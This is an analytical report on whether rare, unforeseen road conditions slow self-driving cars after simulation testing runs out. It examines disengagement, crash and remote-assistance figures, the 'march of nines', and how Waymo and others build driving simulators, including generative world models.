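# Whether unforeseen road conditions slow self-driving cars once simulation testing is exhausted

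## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can complete a trip with no person at the controls. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system. A system's operating conditions, or "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is approved to drive. SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes under a person's constant supervision. Today's driverless taxis are at Level 4, where the car needs no supervision within its operating conditions.

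Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, with about 500,000 paid rides a week in December 2026. By August its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. In simulation, a computer feeds the driving system artificial or recorded sensor readings and calculates what the car would have done. The simplest kind replays a recording in which the other cars move as they originally did, whatever the system does. In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next. If it brakes, for example, the simulated driver behind has to react.

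According to a common argument, simulation takes a car to the point where it handles 95 to 99 percent of driving, and then progress slows because no simulator contains the situations that remain. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the second half of this argument in a January 2026 post, which appears in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Calls Out Automakers For Doing 'Very Little'*. He wrote that reaching 99 percent is easy, but the long tail after that is "super hard to solve".

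### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A simulator contains only what its makers, or the data they gave it, put there.
2. Real roads have a long tail of other conditions: very many kinds of situation, each rare, but together common enough to matter.
3. The faults that remain in a car that handles 95 to 99 percent of driving lie mostly in that tail.
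4. Developers can find those faults only by driving on real roads, which is slow.

Deployment of self-driving cars slows once simulated testing is exhausted. Simulated testing is exhausted when more of it no longer reveals new kinds of failure, though driving on real roads still does.

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives a precise version of Premise 1. Even with a perfect simulator, someone would still have to choose which events to simulate, and running more miles would not add the events they left out. Rerunning the same tests and fixing the system until it passes removes only the bugs those tests can find, a problem software testers call the pesticide paradox.

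Even if a simulator contains only what its makers put in, it can combine those contents into scenes that nobody has witnessed. The contents can also include much that the makers have never seen, because some simulators now start from far more than one company's driving logs. Waymo (2026), for example, built one on a general video model.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. A rare situation that a driving system may not handle is usually called an edge case. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses a lottery to explain why collected data misses such cases. The results of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly include no grand prize, even though that is the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important. Many edge cases involve only familiar objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the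 person cross and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and signs, but the right behavior depends on how they are combined.

Whether premise 3 can be tested depends on what "edge case" means. Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, however common it is on the street. He accepts that, by this definition, a car that makes a mistake has met an edge case unless its equipment was defective. That may be a good rule for a safety engineer, because it stops companies from dismissing a failure as a freak event. But it makes premise 3 true whatever happens on the road, so the premise explains nothing. For a test, "edge case" has to mean a situation that is rare on the road, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

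On that reading, premise 3 could well be false. The business newsletter Tech Brew reported in February 2026 that many robotaxi mishaps involve situations too common to count as edge cases, such as school buses. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, expects AI to plateau in the physical world. Yet his leading example is a recall of Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones, and he notes that construction is hardly rare.

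Premise 3 also assumes that a car will tend to fail in situations it has not met before. Ed Olson, chief executive of the robotaxi developer May Mobility, told Tech Brew that this is true of systems that memorize cases but need not be true of systems that reason. A 16-year-old fresh from driver's education has seen very little and copes anyway. Olson has a commercial interest in this view because he sells a system that reasons, but the logic is sound. A long tail of situations leads to a long tail of faults only if the car cannot generalize.

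In premise 4, "only by driving" can mean driving of any kind, including by humans, or only driving with nobody in the car. Koopman, Kane and Black accept that observing rare events takes as many road miles as ever, but note that ordinary cars with human drivers can do much of the observing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons* disagrees in part. Its tenth lesson is that driving with nobody in the car reveals novel situations that human supervisors or simulations inadvertently hide. The speed of the search depends on the size of the fleet. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet will meet a once-in-10-million-mile situation about every two and a half weeks, but will take almost five years to meet a once-in-a-billion-mile one.

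Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also requires that operators wait for the faults to go away before they expand. They could instead narrow the operating conditions or use remote assistance, in which a person at a distance answers a driverless car's queries or suggests a path. Koopman thinks the industry has already given up on catching every edge case and has turned to remote staff so that it can keep growing. If he is right, the number of cars can increase while edge cases remain unsolved, and the effects will show up in staffing and incidents before they show up in growth.

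### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

People on both sides call the troublesome conditions "unforeseen", and the word runs together four things that need different remedies.

Some conditions are unimagined, meaning that nobody who designs the tests has thought of them. Koopman recalls a scene that was probably not on any test designer's list. He came upon a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something looked odd, so he slowed down, and then saw that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between the person and the dog, he would have snagged the leash.

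Other conditions are untested, even though someone thought of them or easily could have. Koopman's team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Rain is easy to foresee, and one simulated pedestrian in a yellow raincoat would have exposed the fault.

A simulator can also model a condition badly, so that the developer runs the test but gets the wrong result. Waymo's example is a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. In a replayed recording, the surrounding traffic does not react to the self-driving car, so an evasive swerve that would have caused a second collision can pass the test.

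The last group is unsolved conditions, which the developer knows about and has tested but the car still handles incorrectly. School buses seem to be an example. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behavior is hard to correct in systems that learn driving as a single task, from sensor readings to steering.

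The argument fully applies only to unimagined conditions, because developers can first discover those only on the road. It partly applies to badly simulated conditions, since exposing the error takes real driving, but once the developer corrects the simulator, the car can easily practice there again. Untested conditions require a longer list of tests, which takes attention and computer time rather than years on the road. Unsolved conditions are already known. A company held back by school buses has a hard problem, but driving more miles in search of unusual conditions will not help solve it.

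Outsiders cannot always tell a condition nobody imagined from one that developers merely left untested, because developers rarely publish their lists of tests. As a rough check, outsiders can look for the condition in a driver's manual, a traffic code or an earlier incident report, since its appearance there would show that somebody had imagined it.

### Who argues for the claim, and who against

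Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, has pressed the edge-case problem since at least 2016. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, his fullest statement of it, was published in August 2023 and reprints much of a 2016 interview with him. Marcus argues that a learning system does well when the world resembles its training data and badly when it does not. By his account, driverless cars were therefore terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but doubtful in snow, in New York traffic, or in front of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still work out that a crowd in the street is a reason to stop and wait, but a car that has only stored examples may not. More complicated domains have more outliers, and nobody can list them all.

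By 2023 Marcus conceded that snow and rain, which had been among his main examples, had become less of a problem. He maintained the rest of his argument because the "unknown unknowns seemingly never end". His new evidence came from San Francisco, in the days after California let the operators Cruise and Waymo carry passengers there around the clock. One car drove into wet concrete. Ten others stalled in a busy street because they had lost contact with their control center. The wet concrete fits his argument, though a test designer might have thought of it. The stalled cars don't, because a communications link failed and nothing on the road was strange. Marcus doesn't sell robotaxis, but he heads an organization concerned with trustworthy AI and hosts a podcast, and his reputation is tied to the forecast.

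Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, puts the argument in engineering terms. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that surprises might be too many and too rare for developers to remove by driving until something fails and then fixing it. He now says an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it can be reached at all. He sells a book on the subject, and Foretellix's *The Tesla crash, Tsunamis and spec errors* (2016) links him to the company Edge Case Research.

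Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022 (Electrek, 2025), supports the claim less directly. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done" and called its progress a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes as much work as the one before. But much of his criticism was that Waymo's cars were uneconomical and had more people working behind the scenes than riders suppose. He also favors Tesla's approach over Waymo's, and said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

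The companies that defend simulation all stand to gain from it. Waymo says closed-loop simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. In the same list of lessons, it also says nothing can replace driverless miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this second lesson favors the company with the most driverless miles.

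Waabi, a Toronto developer of self-driving trucks, goes further. Waabi (2022) estimated that road testing alone would take thousands of vehicles thousands of years, and offered its simulator as the way to avoid most of that testing. *AI self-driving startup Waabi creates made-in-Toronto autonomous vehicle driving school* (Electric Autonomy, 2022) quotes its founder, Raquel Urtasun, calling rivals' millions of road miles "a negative". Waabi was a newcomer with few road miles of its own, so this view suited its interests. The chipmaker Nvidia supplies developers with tools for training and simulation. In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced driving models, a simulator and datasets for the long tail of rare driving situations, and in June NVIDIA (2026) added a program that generates rare driving scenes in large numbers.

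### What each side predicts

If the claim is right, driverless cars in service should fail mostly in rare situations, most of them unimagined or badly simulated, and new kinds of failure should keep appearing as the cars drive more miles. Koopman expects problems from edge cases to increase as long as companies keep expanding. If simulation does cover rare situations, cars should usually cope with one the first time they meet it, and new kinds of failure should become scarcer per mile. If the failures instead happen mostly in common situations that the developer already knew about, premise 3 is false, and simulation has also fallen short, since a common situation such as meeting a school bus is easy to simulate.

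The two sides also disagree about repairs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) promises "rapid, targeted improvements" from an automated critic that looks for subtle faults in the car's driving. Koopman doubts that retraining reliably works. Researchers can measure the time from the first recorded failure to a fix that holds, and check whether the same failure returns after a software recall. In a software recall, a company files a safety defect notice with the US regulator NHTSA and fixes the defect by updating the software. A slow repair supports the claim only if the time was spent finding the problem or gathering road data about it.

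Marcus, Brooks and Musk have made dated forecasts of how widely driverless cars will operate. Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, expected truly driverless cars to stay in a modest number of cities that year, mostly in good weather. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has his own robot company, holds in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that driverless taxis will not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned on ten in 2026, so reaching 50 would take a fivefold increase in a single year. Musk is much more optimistic. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reported that Musk told shareholders on December 3, 2026 that he was 99 percent confident Tesla's cars would drive unsupervised "everywhere on Earth next year".

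Brooks could win that bet even if the claim is false, because other obstacles could also slow growth. Ehsan lists several, including each country's rules for driverless operation and the question of who pays after a crash, and a shortage of cars or money would have the same effect. Slow growth supports the claim when an operator delays a launch, or withdraws from a class of roads, because its cars met conditions there that testing had not prepared them for. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, picks the rate of human intervention as the key measure. Fast growth is evidence against the claim if the cars need less help per mile as the fleet expands, but not if the operator expands by hiring more remote staff to help them.

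## Turning "95 to 99 percent" into a failure rate

Musk's "99 percent" has no unit. It could mean that a car handles 99 percent of its miles, its rides, its time on the road, or the kinds of situation it meets. These would be very different cars, especially in a fleet the size of Waymo's. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo reported 400,000 trips and more than 4 million miles a week, or about 10 miles per trip, counting the empty miles between passengers. At that rate, December's 500,000 weekly rides would come to roughly 5 million miles. "Failure" here means any event in which the car did not drive properly on its own, from a needless stop to a crash.

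### Four units

Suppose the car handles 99 percent of its miles, and each bad mile contains one failure. It then fails once every 100 miles on average, and the fleet has 50,000 failures a week. Suppose instead that it handles 99 percent of its rides, each 10 miles long, and each bad ride contains one failure. It then fails once every 1,000 miles, and the fleet has 5,000 failures a week. The failure rate is ten times lower because the 99 percent refers to rides instead of miles.

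The percentage of time a car drives without human help doesn't determine how often it fails. A 10-mile ride at an average of 15 miles an hour lasts 40 minutes, so a car that drives without help 99 percent of the time averages 24 seconds of help per ride. That could be one short question on every ride or one 40-minute rescue every 100 rides.

The percentage is hardest to interpret when it counts kinds of situation. If a list has 1,000 kinds and the car fails at 10, each of which occurs once in a million miles, the fleet has 50 failures a week. If one of the 10 occurs once in 1,000 miles, as a stopped school bus might, that kind alone causes 5,000 failures a week. The percentage also depends on how the list's author divides up situations. Splitting "construction zone" into 50 layouts that the car can manage raises the percentage without changing the car.

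| What the percentage counts | At 95 percent | At 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | one failure per 20 miles; 250,000 a week | one per 100 miles; 50,000 a week |
| Rides | one failure per 200 miles; 25,000 a week | one per 1,000 miles; 5,000 a week |
| Time without human help | 2 minutes of help per ride | 24 seconds of help per ride |
| Kinds of situation | depends how common the other 5 percent are | depends how common the other 1 percent are |

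Human drivers crash far less often than a car with these success rates fails. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States in 2018, or one per 213,000 miles. Waymo's human benchmark for the areas it serves is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles (one per 265,000) and 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death (one per 4.8 million). By the 2018 estimate, people complete about 99.9995 percent of their miles without a crash. A car that handles 99 percent of its rides fails about 200 times as often as people crash, and one that handles 99 percent of its miles fails about 2,000 times as often.

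Most failures are not crashes, though. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an analysis of California test records, cites an earlier finding of one accident per 178 disengagements, the events in which a test driver or the system ends automated driving. If the same ratio held for the car that fails once per 1,000 miles, it would crash once per 178,000 miles, which is close to the human figure. But the ratio can't be applied to cars without a driver, because it comes from test cars, most of which had someone at the wheel whose job was to take over before anything happened.

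### Disengagements and crash reports

Until April 2026, California's annual disengagement report was the closest thing to a public failure rate. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that, from 2014, companies testing in the state had to report how far their cars drove and how often a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or other concern. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists the final results, for 2025. Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3.3 million test miles, or one per 19,234 miles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had one per 60,682 miles, and Nuro, which supplies driving systems to Uber, had one per 646.

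The DMV reports are a poor basis for concluding that Zoox's cars are three times as reliable as Waymo's, although the figures suggest it. The DMV does not intend the reports for comparing companies. Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report, and the reports do not record the type of road. The figures also depend partly on how much the test driver trusts the car. One study in the 2024 review found that automatic disengagements had become rarer while manual ones remained frequent, and attributed this to a lack of trust in the technology.

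A bigger problem is that companies do not have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its disengagement rate excludes its commercial driving, which is on the streets it knows best. The rate covers only test driving, which a company has good reason to do where its cars still perform poorly.

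Crash reports cover commercial service as well. NHTSA requires operators to report any contact that causes damage or injury, and companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. That count means little without the miles driven, and it looks worse than the human record because it includes minor bumps that people seldom report. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of human drivers' property-damage crashes are never reported to the police.

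Crash reports also miss many failures. A car that stalls in an intersection, blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus may not appear in the crash data if it doesn't hit anything. It is also not always clear who caused a crash. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the crashes that companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022. A driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi is usually at fault, but in 2023 NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were provoking such crashes by braking hard unnecessarily, and Cruise later recalled its software.

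### Remote assistance

For a car with nobody inside, the closest equivalent of a disengagement is a request for remote assistance. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed its rate in November 2023, shortly after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The New York Times had reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied in a Hacker News comment, reprinted by Gizmodo, that the cars had remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company then told CNBC that a remote-assistance session began every four to five miles. According to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), Vogt defended the rate by saying that a session often began before it was clear that the car needed help, and that many sessions ended before a human looked.

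Cruise's cars were therefore autonomous 96 to 98 percent of the time, which is within the range where progress is claimed to slow. They requested help about twice in a 10-mile ride, for perhaps half a minute each time. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives a much lower rate for disengagements, one per 28,520 miles in 2020. The two rates are for the same company, three years apart, and differ by a factor of about 6,000.

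Vogt also wrote that the rate of assistance was already low enough that there was no "huge cost benefit" in reducing it much further. He had an interest in saying so, but leaving the rate there is a reasonable business decision. It also makes the rate harder to interpret, because if requests per mile stop falling, the car may have reached its limit, or the company may have decided that remote staff are cheaper than more engineering.

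In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies how many sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions changed the car's plan. Cruise had disclosed these figures, but all seven companies declined to, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The truck developer Aurora said the frequency "varies" (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies count sessions differently. Tesla skipped the question. Waymo called the rate a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

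Motional came closest to giving data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. That suggests its cars have become better at going around them. But these are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether Motional's cars need less help overall.

Markey also examined the quality of the help. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. About half of them are in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one. Average one-way signal delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and no federal standard defines an acceptable delay. Every company assured Markey that its system would reject dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on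 incorrect information from a remote agent. A log of assistance sessions could easily list that session as resolved. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote agents.

Public staffing figures don't show whether Waymo's cars need help less often than Cruise's did. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one per 43 cars. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, which works out to about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty. An agent who did nothing but answer 30-second requests could handle 120 in that hour, or about one for every three miles driven. Waymo's staffing is therefore consistent with a request rate even higher than Cruise's, if the requests were short, but also with a far lower one.

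### The march of nines

Karpathy made two statements about percentages that people often quote in support of the claim. The first is from a 2020 talk at the computer vision conference CVPR, when he worked at Tesla. Datagen's *Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Production* quotes him as saying, "You cannot do just 95% and call it a day." His reason was that customers already had the product, so Tesla had to deal with the long tail. His examples were all stop signs: ones that apply only to some drivers, ones on school buses, ones held by a person, and ones half hidden behind a vehicle. The 95 percent is therefore closest to a share of the kinds of situation that a car with a human supervisor can handle within one perception task. Karpathy was explaining why 95 percent is not good enough to sell, and he did not predict that progress would slow there.

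Karpathy's second statement is his "march of nines" from October 2025, which strangecosmos reprints at length in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. Something that works 90 percent of the time, like a good demonstration, has its first nine. The second nine is 99 percent and the third is 99.9 percent. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was close. He estimated that his five years at Tesla had brought "maybe three nines or two nines", and added that he didn't know which.

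His rule of equal work per nine is easy to write down. Let p be the share of rides (or miles) that fail, W the total work done so far, and w the work that one nine costs. Then

p = 10^(−W/w)

and every further w of work divides the failures by ten. A team that works at a steady pace goes from 90 percent to 99, then to 99.9 and 99.99. On a chart of percentages, it gains 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and the line seems to go flat somewhere between 95 and 99 percent. On a logarithmic chart of failures, the same progress is a straight line. So a car can appear to stall at exactly the point the claim names while its failure rate keeps falling as fast as ever. For a real slowdown, the later nines would have to cost more than the earlier ones.

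The rule also shows how much the choice of unit matters. If the 99 percent refers to rides, the car fails once per 1,000 miles and needs 2.3 more nines to match the human crash rate of one per 213,000 miles. At the pace Karpathy remembers, two or three nines in five years, that would take about four to six years. If the 99 percent refers to miles, the car needs 3.3 more nines, which would take about five and a half to eight years. These estimates are very rough because Karpathy gave no unit either, and because they treat every failure as a crash, which is unrealistic.

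There is good reason to doubt that each nine costs the same. Rarer faults take longer to encounter, so a developer who finds faults only by driving would need at least ten times as many miles for each new nine. The cost per nine stays level only if miles become much cheaper, as they did for Tesla when its customers began supplying them, or if the developer finds faults another way, such as simulation. A car that generalizes well would also help, because fixing one fault would prevent others that nobody had found yet. If Karpathy is right that each nine costs the same, premise 4 is somewhat doubtful, at least in the version where a company must find faults through its own test driving.

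Waymo's early disengagement figures look like a march of nines. The distance per disengagement rose from 5,600 miles in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and Crowe gives 29,945 for 2020. This is a gain of about 0.7 of a nine in three years, with no sign of a plateau. The later figures do not fit this pattern. The table compares the 2025 results with earlier ones, including a figure for Zoox from *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) and one for Nuro from The Verge.

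| Company | Earlier miles per disengagement | In 2025 | Change in nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 29,945 (2020) | 19,234 | −0.2 |
| Zoox | about 1,700 (December 2017 to November 2019) | 60,682 | +1.6 |
| Nuro | 2,022 (2019) | 646 | −0.5 |

The reported miles probably changed, since Waymo's cars are unlikely to have become less reliable in the years when the company took its drivers out and opened service in city after city. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that test miles across all companies fell from over 9 million to 4.5 million in 2024. They were back above 9 million a year later. Nuro's figures cover different products, since the company was working on a delivery vehicle in 2019 and a robotaxi for Uber in 2025. Zoox's gain is the only one of the three that fits steady improvement, and it rests on 20 disengagements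 in the final year.

Even a clean series would not test Karpathy's rule about the work each nine takes, because it would track only time. None of these records includes how much work a company put into reliability. If Waymo doubled its engineering effort between 2017 and 2020, a straight line over those years would mean that each nine was taking more work. The data are compatible with every nine taking the same amount of work, and also with later nines taking more work as budgets grew.

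The rules California adopted on April 28, 2026 drop disengagement reports and require companies to report, among other things, "vehicle immobilizations" in both driverless testing and commercial service. An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when a person drives the car away, in person or remotely, or retrieves it. The state's Public Utilities Commission uses a broader measure, the "stoppage event", a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

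The two can give very different results. Waymo (2026) told the commission that its cars had 1,593 stoppage events in 11 hours during the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025. It published that count voluntarily and maintains that its routine stoppage data are confidential. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 could have counted as immobilizations. Under the new rules, an operator could improve its record by hiring more remote agents, without improving the car's driving.

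## Building simulated tests and what goes into them

If each added nine of reliability is to take no more effort than the last, developers need a way to find rarer faults without driving ten times as far. Simulation is the main candidate, but the faults it can find depend on how developers build the tests. They choose a scene, produce sensor readings for it, set how other road users behave, run the driving software and score the result, and any of these steps can leave something out.

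### From scene to score

A developer can find a test scene, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, in a log (a recording of a real drive), write it from a list of situations worth testing, or have a generator produce it. Logs are limited to what the fleet has encountered, and lists to what people have thought of. A generator can go beyond both, but its output still depends on what it was given. Scenes also go out of date. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) mentions parklets, the seating areas that appeared in parking spaces in 2020, as something its simulator had to incorporate from real driving.

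Next, a full simulator computes what the turning car's cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) would detect. Many research simulators skip this step and give the software a correct list of every object's position and speed. Researchers call this privileged planning because it tests only the planner, the part of the software that picks the car's path. The early perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing would have passed such a test, since the simulator would have given the planner the exact position of the person in the raincoat.

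The other road users can repeat their recorded movements, follow simple rules or imitate real traffic. Rule-followers typically keep to the middle of the lane and a safe distance behind the car in front. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, point out that rule-followers do not negotiate over who yields, force their way into a merge or obey a flagger. The imitation model in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* matched ordinary traffic well, but its vehicles crashed unrealistically often because the training data held too few dangerous moments. Its developers had to add a separate check that spots coming conflicts and lets only some of them go ahead.

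A simulation can run the same software that drives the real car, but a driverless taxi also depends on its brakes, its data link and its remote agents. Simulating the driving software alone would have missed both the lost connection that stalled ten cars in San Francisco in 2023 and the remote agent's bad advice about a school bus. Short tests also miss failures that develop slowly. In nuPlan, a public simulator that many researchers use, a test lasts 15 seconds, so a car that picks the wrong lane and gets stuck a minute later can pass.

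Finally, a program scores the drive, usually by checking for collisions, departures from the road, discomfort and lack of progress. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that speeds up when it should yield. If the other simulated driver gives way, there is no crash and the planner passes. Scoring rules can also penalize good driving. Ghosh and colleagues note that nuPlan's rules deduct points for entering a closed or oncoming lane, even where cones or a flagger leave no other legal path.

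### Four kinds of simulator

Waymo's early simulator, Carcraft, began as a way to play back recorded drives, according to *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*. Engineers then learned to vary the recordings, so that one car cutting off another on a roundabout became thousands of scenarios. *The Virtual World Helps Waymo Learn Advanced Real-World Driving Skills*, from Let's Talk Self-Driving, reports up to 25,000 virtual cars and 10 million simulated miles a day. By April 2020, Waymo was simulating 20 million miles a day and had reached 15 billion in total, according to its *Off road, but not offline* (2020).

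In a plain replay of a recorded drive, the traffic cannot react to the car, and the recorded sensor readings no longer match the car's position once new software drives it differently. By 2020, Waymo was addressing both problems by making the other road users react and computing new sensor readings from the car's new position.

Simulation City, which Waymo introduced in 2021, could simulate whole trips, including a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco. It drew on Waymo's 20 million road miles, federal crash data and studies of ordinary drivers. In Waymo's example of a tailgater at an intersection, a driver picked at random will probably brake in time, so a single test would probably miss the distracted driver who doesn't. The simulator therefore draws many outcomes from a distribution based on real traffic, which gives Waymo the range of outcomes and how often to expect each. Two years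 later, Waymo (2023) released Waymax, a lightweight simulator for outside researchers.

Reconstruction uses camera and lidar recordings to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, which the simulator can render from new positions. A popular technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs of color. The result can look very good close to the recorded route but breaks down farther away, because the cameras didn't record areas that were hidden from them, such as the space behind a parked truck.

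A generative world model is a neural network that learned from video how scenes look and change. It produces the sensor readings directly and adjusts them to the car's actions. It can show what is behind the truck, but that part is invented.

| Kind of simulator | Starting material | Do other road users react? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with changes | A recorded drive | Only if the developer adds reactions | Starts from what the fleet has met |
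| Closed-loop simulation with learned road users | Patterns in recorded traffic | Yes | Behavior too rare to learn |
| Reconstruction | Camera and lidar recordings | Depends on the traffic model added to it | Views far from the recorded route |
| Generative world model | Large collections of video, plus driving data | They can | Invented details may be wrong |

Developers mix these methods. A single test might use a reconstructed street, learned traffic and a generated snowstorm.

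### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced its own generative simulator, the Waymo World Model. It runs on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces realistic scenes a user can move through. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google released Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, in late October. Waymo says most generative driving simulators learn only from the road data their makers collected. Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings in the form its cars' sensors would deliver.

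Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can rerun a recorded event with different driving actions, for example to test whether a car that yielded could have safely gone ahead. They can edit the scene layout by changing the roads and traffic signals, adding other road users and deciding how those road users behave. They can also write a prompt to change the weather or the time of day, or to create a new scene.

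The model can also convert video from a dashcam or phone into a simulation of what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have picked up in the same place. Waymo's examples include drives in Norway and Death Valley. Waymo considers this the most realistic use of the model because the scenes are based on real footage. Long scenes take more computing, and their quality is harder to keep stable, so Waymo made a more efficient version for situations such as negotiating a narrow street.

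The boldest claim is that the model lets Waymo explore situations its fleet never directly observed. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume, snow on a street lined with palm trees, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. We can safely assume the fleet had never observed most of these, which weakens premise 1.

Prompts let engineers quickly test conditions they can name, such as the elephant, but they help less with conditions nobody has imagined. The model could perhaps generate Koopman's dog on its cable leash, but an engineer would first have to think of it. Converting dashcam footage is more promising for these conditions because other people's cameras record things that nobody at Waymo has imagined, although a person or program still has to notice that a clip is worth converting.

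It is also hard to check whether simulated scenes of unusual events are accurate. Waymo can compare a simulated left turn with many real ones, but it presumably has few lidar recordings of tornadoes, so the model has to infer those readings from ordinary video and from lidar recordings of other things. An image can look convincing to a person even if the accompanying lidar readings are wrong, in which case the car is practicing on readings that a real tornado wouldn't produce.

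Waymo's announcement doesn't report how well the generated scenes predict what its cars do on the road, how many faults the model has exposed, or what share of the scenes engineers had to discard. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Generating a condition does not prove that the car can handle it. The Chinese site DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) pointed out that three months after Waymo showed its flooded cul-de-sac, it recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid standing water.

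### The curse of rarity

Even a perfect simulator of ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the real difficulty behind talk of the long tail is that dangerous events are very rare and arise from combinations of a great many variables, such as weather, road layout and other people's behavior. In their view, the exact shape of the distribution matters little.

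Their mathematical argument concerns how a neural network learns. At each training step, the network looks at a batch of examples and computes an average correction to its settings. Suppose that only dangerous moments carry useful information about danger, and that they make up a share P(B) of the data. Liu and Feng define the rarity of those moments as

r = −log₁₀ P(B)

If one moment in a million is dangerous, r is 6. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of the correction (its random scatter from one batch to the next) is at least 10^r times as large as it would be if the network used only the dangerous moments. When r is 6, the variance is at least a million times as large, and averaging it away would take about a million times as much data.

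Liu and Feng estimate that existing methods for handling lopsided data work up to a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

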